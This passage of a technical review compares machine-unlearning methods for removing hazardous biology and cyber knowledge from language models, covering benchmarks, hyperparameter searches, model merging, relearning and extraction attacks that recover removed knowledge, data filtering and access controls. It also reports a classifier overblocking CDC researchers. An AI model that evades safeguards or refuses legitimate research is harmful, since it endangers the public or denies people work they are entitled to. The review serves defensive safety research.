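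The table compares GROM with SimNPO. Lower is better for the forget measure and higher is better for the retain measure.

| Task | Measures (forget / retain) | Original | SimNPO | GROM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% version | answer probability / utility | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.60 |
| WMDP, biology | WMDP accuracy / MMLU accuracy | 73% / 65% | 25% / 44% | 29% / 55% |
| MUSE News | knowledge of forget / retain articles | 62.9 / 54.3 | 44.8 / 39.7 | 24.0 / 26.4 |
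| MUSE Books | knowledge of forget / retain text | 58.3 / 67.0 | 0.0 / 48.3 | 36.9 / 65.6 |

GROM did best on TOFU, where it lost no utility. On the other tasks, the two methods balanced forgetting and retaining differently. On MUSE News, GROM's edit removed more than half of the knowledge it was meant to retain, and a larger λ might have preserved more of it.

Batorski and colleagues report that GROM has the best overall score on both MUSE News and MUSE Books. That ranking depends on privacy leakage, one of the three forgetting measures in their score. Without it, SimNPO would lead GROM by 58.0 to 53.3 on News and by 74.1 to 73.0 on Books. Some of the competing runs may also have been poorly tuned. Gradient difference had a retain score of only 0.13 out of 100 on MUSE Books, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained 44.2 with the same method in their quantization study.

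GROM's edits survived quantization better than SimNPO's. Rounding to 4 bits raised the SimNPO model's word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books from 0 to 72.5 out of 100, but raised the GROM model's only from 2.4 to 2.9. A user who tunes GROM at full precision may therefore have less reason to worry that 4-bit rounding will bring back the forgotten text, although rounding also lowered GROM's retain score on Books from 65.6 to 45.1.

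### Merging finished runs

UnlearningSoup keeps the usual training methods but replaces some training runs with mixtures of the trained models' weights. Yang and colleagues found that a mixture of unlearned models often does better than any of its component models on the deviation score, which combines forgetting and retention. They propose one procedure for the start of a search and another for the end.

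The procedure for the start, EfficientSoup, needs the original model and two unlearned ones:

1. Measure the two unlearned models and take the better one.
2. Try mixtures of this model and the original, repeatedly narrowing the range of proportions as in a binary search, and keep the best mixture.
3. Search in the same way between that mixture and the other unlearned model.

EfficientSoup searches for the best balance of forgetting and retention, whereas Wang and colleagues use mixing to compare methods. EfficientSoup's second search can also reach models that don't lie on the line between the original model and the model from either run.

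PerformanceSoup is for users who have already trained and tested several models. It gives each model a performance score P, which is 1 minus its deviation score on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with the best model and adds the others in order of P, leaving out any that make the result worse. Each model's share of the mixture is its P divided by the sum of the P values of all the models included.

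With invented scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the first two models would get shares of 53% and 47%, and adding the third would change them to 40%, 35% and 25%. Even a clearly weaker model would make up a quarter of the mixture, so the test after each addition is an important safeguard.

Yang and colleagues report that UnlearningSoup makes choosing a configuration 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient, which corresponds to 58% to 70% less time. The costs of training and testing show where such savings can come from. In one of their examples, finding the best settings took up to seven training runs. The table compares seven runs, each tested once, with two runs and ten tests of mixtures, using the times for gradient difference given earlier:

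| Task | One run | One test | Seven runs | Two runs and ten mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% version, Llama-3.2-1B | 10.45 minutes | 0.05 minutes | 74 minutes | 21 minutes |
| MUSE Books | 90 GPU-minutes | 8 GPU-minutes | 686 GPU-minutes | 260 GPU-minutes |

The saving is larger on TOFU because testing is much quicker there. PerformanceSoup can't save anything on runs a user has already finished, but it can replace further runs.

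In the same example, moving to another dataset or model required six more tuning runs, so the old settings hardly helped. EfficientSoup would need two new runs. Each run still needs a learning rate and a λ, but these values can be less exact because the mixing afterwards corrects part of the error. Settings that cause slightly too much forgetting are safer, because mixing in the original weights can only weaken an edit.

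## What this means for removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is harder to tune for hazardous knowledge than for TOFU's fictitious authors, because the user has no complete forget set and no retrained reference model, and also has to preserve the model's knowledge of related, legitimate science.

### Why the right amount of forgetting is unclear

Hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful science. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, points out that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. As with the question about Botox in BLUR, a user has to decide exactly which knowledge to remove before testing whether a configuration removes it.

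In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They use the WMDP biology questions as their target and don't try to settle which knowledge developers should exclude. Unlearning researchers often use the same target, so their hyperparameter searches find settings that suit the benchmark's boundary between dangerous and acceptable knowledge, which may differ from the boundary a developer needs.

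The benchmark also gives no clear stopping point for unlearning. A model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. A model that answered the 405 removed questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 49% on the full set. A configuration that lowers such a model's score to 25% may have damaged its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

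O'Brien and colleagues built the nearest equivalent of a retrained reference model on a small scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without documents about dual-use biology. They also applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, which, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on harmful text.

On the 868 remaining questions, the filtered models scored slightly higher than the model treated with circuit breaking. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored slightly lower and were close to chance. The filters probably missed some documents, so these models are an imperfect reference. The multiple-choice result still suggests that searching for the lowest possible score can make a model score lower than one that never learned the subject.

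Both formats test facts related to biological weapons. Helping someone build one may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools, which these questions don't measure.

### What the tuned methods lose

Yang and colleagues tested UnlearningSoup on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. They started from their best TOFU settings and tuned each of seven methods with five more runs. BS-T in the table is the token method from Li, Wang and colleagues, and LUNAR steers the model towards refusing. The forget score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity.

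| Method | Forget score, tuned | MMLU, tuned | Forget score, EfficientSoup | MMLU, EfficientSoup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.8% | 58.5% | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 27.0% | 44.4% | 26.0% | 49.3% |
| NPO | 28.6% | 50.1% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| SimNPO | 29.0% | 50.5% | 28.2% | 51.8% |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 27.7% | 51.0% | 26.4% | 53.7% |
| SatImp | 27.6% | 51.5% | 26.2% | 52.9% |
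| LUNAR | 27.0% | 50.2% | 26.0% | 50.5% |
| BS-T | 26.6% | 52.6% | 25.9% | 54.1% |

All seven methods brought the forget score close to chance, but they also lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.9 to 14.1 points. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU too, so the original model was only 33.5 points above chance. BS-T lost about 18% of that margin, and gradient difference lost about 42%.

EfficientSoup lowered the forget score slightly further in every case. It recovered 0.3 to 4.9 points on MMLU, at most a little over a third of the loss, and cut GPU time from about seven hours to two and a half. PerformanceSoup recovered 0.1 to 1.8 points. Even the best merged model scored 4.4 points below the original.

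Other methods have smaller reported losses. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes activations while the model runs. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU accuracy by less than one point. This result covers only cybersecurity, and anyone who has the weights can switch the edit off, as with SCALPEL.

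*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, though MMLU accuracy is still below that of the original models. The losses in the table are therefore specific to those seven methods and a short hyperparameter search.

### Damage that MMLU does not detect

Few MMLU questions are about microbiology or cybersecurity, so a model can lose most of its knowledge of these subjects with little effect on its average MMLU score. To measure this loss, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions on topics close to the hazardous biology in WMDP, and another 100 for cybersecurity. The biology questions cover subjects such as diagnostics and the structure of proteins and viruses.

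RMU barely changed the Zephyr-7B model's overall MMLU score, and the model's accuracy on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions fell only from 72% to 69%. But on the new biology questions, its accuracy fell from 98% to 47%. A developer who relied on MMLU would have considered the edited model almost undamaged, even though it might have been useless to a microbiologist.

The table shows results for biology with Llama-3-8B, including the highest WMDP accuracy reached by any of several methods for extracting the removed knowledge. ELM trains the model to respond like a novice in the subject. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forget update that would interfere with retain examples.

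| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP biology, highest after extraction attempts | MMLU | Neighbouring biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

The ELM model revealed less under extraction than the OrthoGrad model and kept more of the neighbouring biology. But OrthoGrad looks better under the rule that Diamant and colleagues used to choose configurations, because it has a lower WMDP score and almost the same MMLU score. The same could happen when a user compares two configurations of one method, because the usual selection rules don't include extraction or retention of neighbouring knowledge.

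Language models checked the questions on neighbouring biology, but no human biologist did. The two original models answered 98% and 100% of them correctly, compared with 72% and 75% of the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. The new questions may therefore be easier than intended, or their options may give away the answer. A human expert approved the cybersecurity questions, on which RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 96% to 46%. Drops this large are unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 questions, but lost expertise may not be the only cause.

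### Relearning as a third aim

A model can score near chance on WMDP and well on MMLU but still recover the hazardous knowledge after a little further training. Resistance to this relearning is a third aim alongside forgetting and utility. A hyperparameter search that measures only forgetting and utility can't select for resistance, though it may find a resistant configuration by luck.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested how long forgetting lasts in Zephyr-7B. After NPO, the model scored 26% on WMDP biology. Three passes through a small set of biology texts raised the score to 51%. In a test with 60 texts, the score reached 63%, close to the original model's. A version of NPO designed to resist relearning limited it to 36% in the same test.

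Relearning can also happen by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text, with no hazardous material. A company could therefore restore the knowledge by adapting an unlearned model to its own documents.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, include relearning in the hyperparameter search. In every trial, they unlearn, retrain the edited model on the forget data for a fixed time, and then measure how much it knows. They reject trials that damage the model's other abilities too much, allowing a drop of at most one percentage point on MMLU.

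Their method, MUDMAN, has three main parts:

1. It regularly makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on the forget set, then calculates the forgetting update from the copy. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning only deactivates the relevant parts of the network, after which gradients no longer reach them. In the copy, these parts become active again, so training can continue to change them.
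2. Like NGDiff, it scales the forget gradient to a fixed length, which stops forgetting from slowing down late in the run. They found that this also made the method easier to tune.
3. It changes a weight to increase forgetting only if the change should also reduce the retain loss, and skips the weight otherwise.

The third part accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. Sondej and colleagues put that advantage at 40%, but they compared MUDMAN with a version of TAR without its first stage. Their WMDP test used Llama-3.2-1B, which scored only 43.5% after the retraining stage even without unlearning. The test shows that tuning unlearning to resist relearning can work, but not how well MUDMAN would perform on a model that knows far more biology.

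Including relearning makes each trial longer. On WMDP, the relearning stage was half as long as the unlearning stage, which added about 50% to the training time. Because these trials took so long, Sondej and colleagues tuned only two learning rates and took the other values from earlier searches.

A thorough relearning test takes much more compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on hazard-related text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Running that test on 27 configurations would take about 19 days. A more practical plan is to use a short relearning test during the search and the long one on the few best configurations, although a configuration that passes the short test may fail the long one. Other ways of eliciting the knowledge need separate tests, since Sondej and colleagues tuned and tested only against further training.

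Yang and colleagues found that merging models sometimes improved resistance to relearning and sometimes weakened it, so a user has to test the merged model as well as its components.

### The work for each model and domain

Developers can't count on reusing old settings to remove hazardous knowledge, as the different RMU settings for biology and cybersecurity showed. Moving the inference-time method to Zephyr-7B involved a new search for the layer and strength, and the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU. Old settings can still shorten the search. Yang and colleagues found good settings faster when they started from the TOFU values.

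A developer who releases four models a year and wants to remove three domains from each would need 12 hyperparameter searches a year. At the 20 hours estimated earlier for 27 runs on WMDP cybersecurity, these would take 240 hours on two A100 processors, or 480 GPU-hours. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same searches on models 100 times as large would take about 48,000 GPU-hours. A large company could afford this, since pre-training such models takes far more compute.

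Good test questions may be harder to obtain than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Diamant and colleagues skipped having specialists check their 100 biology questions because the review would have taken too much of the specialists' time. Each new domain needs questions about the hazard and about neighbouring expertise, with some held back for the final test.

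### Filtering, distillation and access limits

Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of a model during pre-training, transfer an unlearned model's behaviour to a new network, or control who can use the knowledge. These approaches have settings too:

| Approach | What the developer has to set | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pre-training data | List of suspicious terms, classifier threshold | Under 1% of training compute for the filter, but a new pre-training run to test another setting |
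| Distillation after unlearning | All the unlearning settings, plus how strongly to damage the old weights and how long to train | 60% to 80% of the compute for full retraining at the strongest setting, in small experiments |
| Classifiers and access limits | Blocking threshold, rules for who gets access | Checks on every request, vetting of users, and refusals of legitimate work |

#### Filtering the training data

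O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract suspicious terms from the WMDP forget texts, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of them. The stricter version of their filter removed all these documents, or 8.4% of the main training data. The milder version used a classifier to review the documents flagged in the last part of training and kept many of them.

The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazard-related text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. But measuring how another filtering threshold affects a finished model requires training the model again, so the researchers tested only a few versions and deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

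Removing too much might still harm a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough computing power did best on unfiltered web data, even though much of it was low quality. It studied filters for quality rather than safety, so it only suggests that such harm is possible.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering weakened medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

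Filtering may work less well for other kinds of model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering selectively removed the intended ability from models trained on proteins, but that further training could sometimes bring it back.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to biology questions, and the models used them successfully. Models with circuit breaking resisted this, and combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection. None of the models withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

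Anthropic describes a method called GRAM that avoids training a separate model for each set of domains to remove. During pre-training, it directs knowledge of each dual-use domain, such as virology or nuclear physics, into its own module. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering that domain's data out of training, and the knowledge was about as hard to recover. After training, the developer can choose which domains to remove, but must define the domains beforehand.

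#### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first took a student that had learned the forget data and trained it to imitate a teacher that had never seen that data. The student's outputs became almost identical to the teacher's, but it relearned the forget data much faster than the teacher learned it. A new student that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned the forget data about as slowly as the teacher. The first student's weights evidently still held traces of the forget data that did not show in its outputs.

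Training a new network costs nearly as much as pre-training, so they also developed a cheaper method, UNDO. They unlearn with an ordinary method, damage the resulting weights θ and repair them by distillation from the undamaged model. The damaged weights are

(1 − a) · θ + a · b · N

where N is random noise, a is the share of the old weights to remove, and b sets the noise level. A larger a gives more resistance to relearning but requires a longer repair, while b made less difference. A user who knows how much computing power is available can therefore choose a first and leave b fixed.

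In small models, UNDO at its strongest matched the resistance of full retraining on perfectly filtered data. UNDO also required labels for only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. But these experiments used models of about 100 million parameters and removed either Korean or multiplication and division, which are easier to separate from other knowledge than hazardous biology.

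On WMDP, UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think longer distillation would help, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used to pre-train Gemma.

Unlearning still needs tuning when distillation follows it, because the student copies the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, one teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction, while a teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62%, and its student also did worse. For developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, unlearning the large model first takes little extra compute.

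#### Classifiers and access limits

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen questions and answers with a classifier, a separate model that flags dangerous requests. The company can adjust the classifier's threshold without retraining the main model, but catching more threats means blocking more legitimate research. As an invented example, suppose a service receives a million biology questions a day, 100 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 95 malicious questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

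Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that restrictions on Anthropic's Claude caused such overblocking, interfering with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were studying a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

Access limits can reduce this problem by treating users differently. If a vaccine researcher and an anonymous user ask the same question, the company can answer only the researcher. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) criticises unlearning for removing a concept regardless of who asks about it. But access limits work only while the company controls the model. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the classifier or the identity check.

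### What developers use

Several developers describe such safeguards. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pre-training data of its open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering of harmful content, followed by safety training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists filters on user input and training to refuse harmful requests.

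OpenAI restricts its biology model to trusted organisations, including qualified research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

A brief search of the web and news for 2026 system cards and official reports found no developer that names unlearning as a safeguard in a commercially released model. Researchers have published unlearned versions of Zephyr, but for others to study, not as commercial products. Some developers may use unlearning without disclosing it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are very secretive about how they train their models.

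### One layer of protection or the basis of a safety claim

Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024 and suggested that unlearning could become a practical way to reduce malicious use. Some later evidence supports using it as one safeguard among several. Diamant and colleagues usually recovered much more knowledge when they had the model's weights than when they could only send it prompts. For the OrthoGrad model in the table above, the highest accuracy was 62.5% with the weights and about 25% without them. Unlearning could therefore give some protection to a company that keeps its weights private if its classifier misses a harmful request.

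But this protection is uneven. With ELM on Zephyr-7B, prompts alone raised biology accuracy from 27% to 54%, more than the attempt that used the weights did. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

Critics of unlearning object mainly to relying on it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Some safety cases claim that the model cannot cause a certain harm. O'Brien and colleagues explain that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence for such a claim, but they report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo existing safeguards added after pre-training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more durable method but also warns users not to treat unlearning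 as a complete guarantee of safety.

The two positions are compatible if the developer limits what they claim about unlearning. Unlearning can make hazardous knowledge harder to reach in a model whose weights stay private, and the developer can support that claim by testing the final model, including by trying to extract the knowledge. The published results do not support the claim that an unlearned model with public weights lacks the knowledge. Filtering the training data gives stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that even 10,000 steps is not much training for someone determined to restore it.
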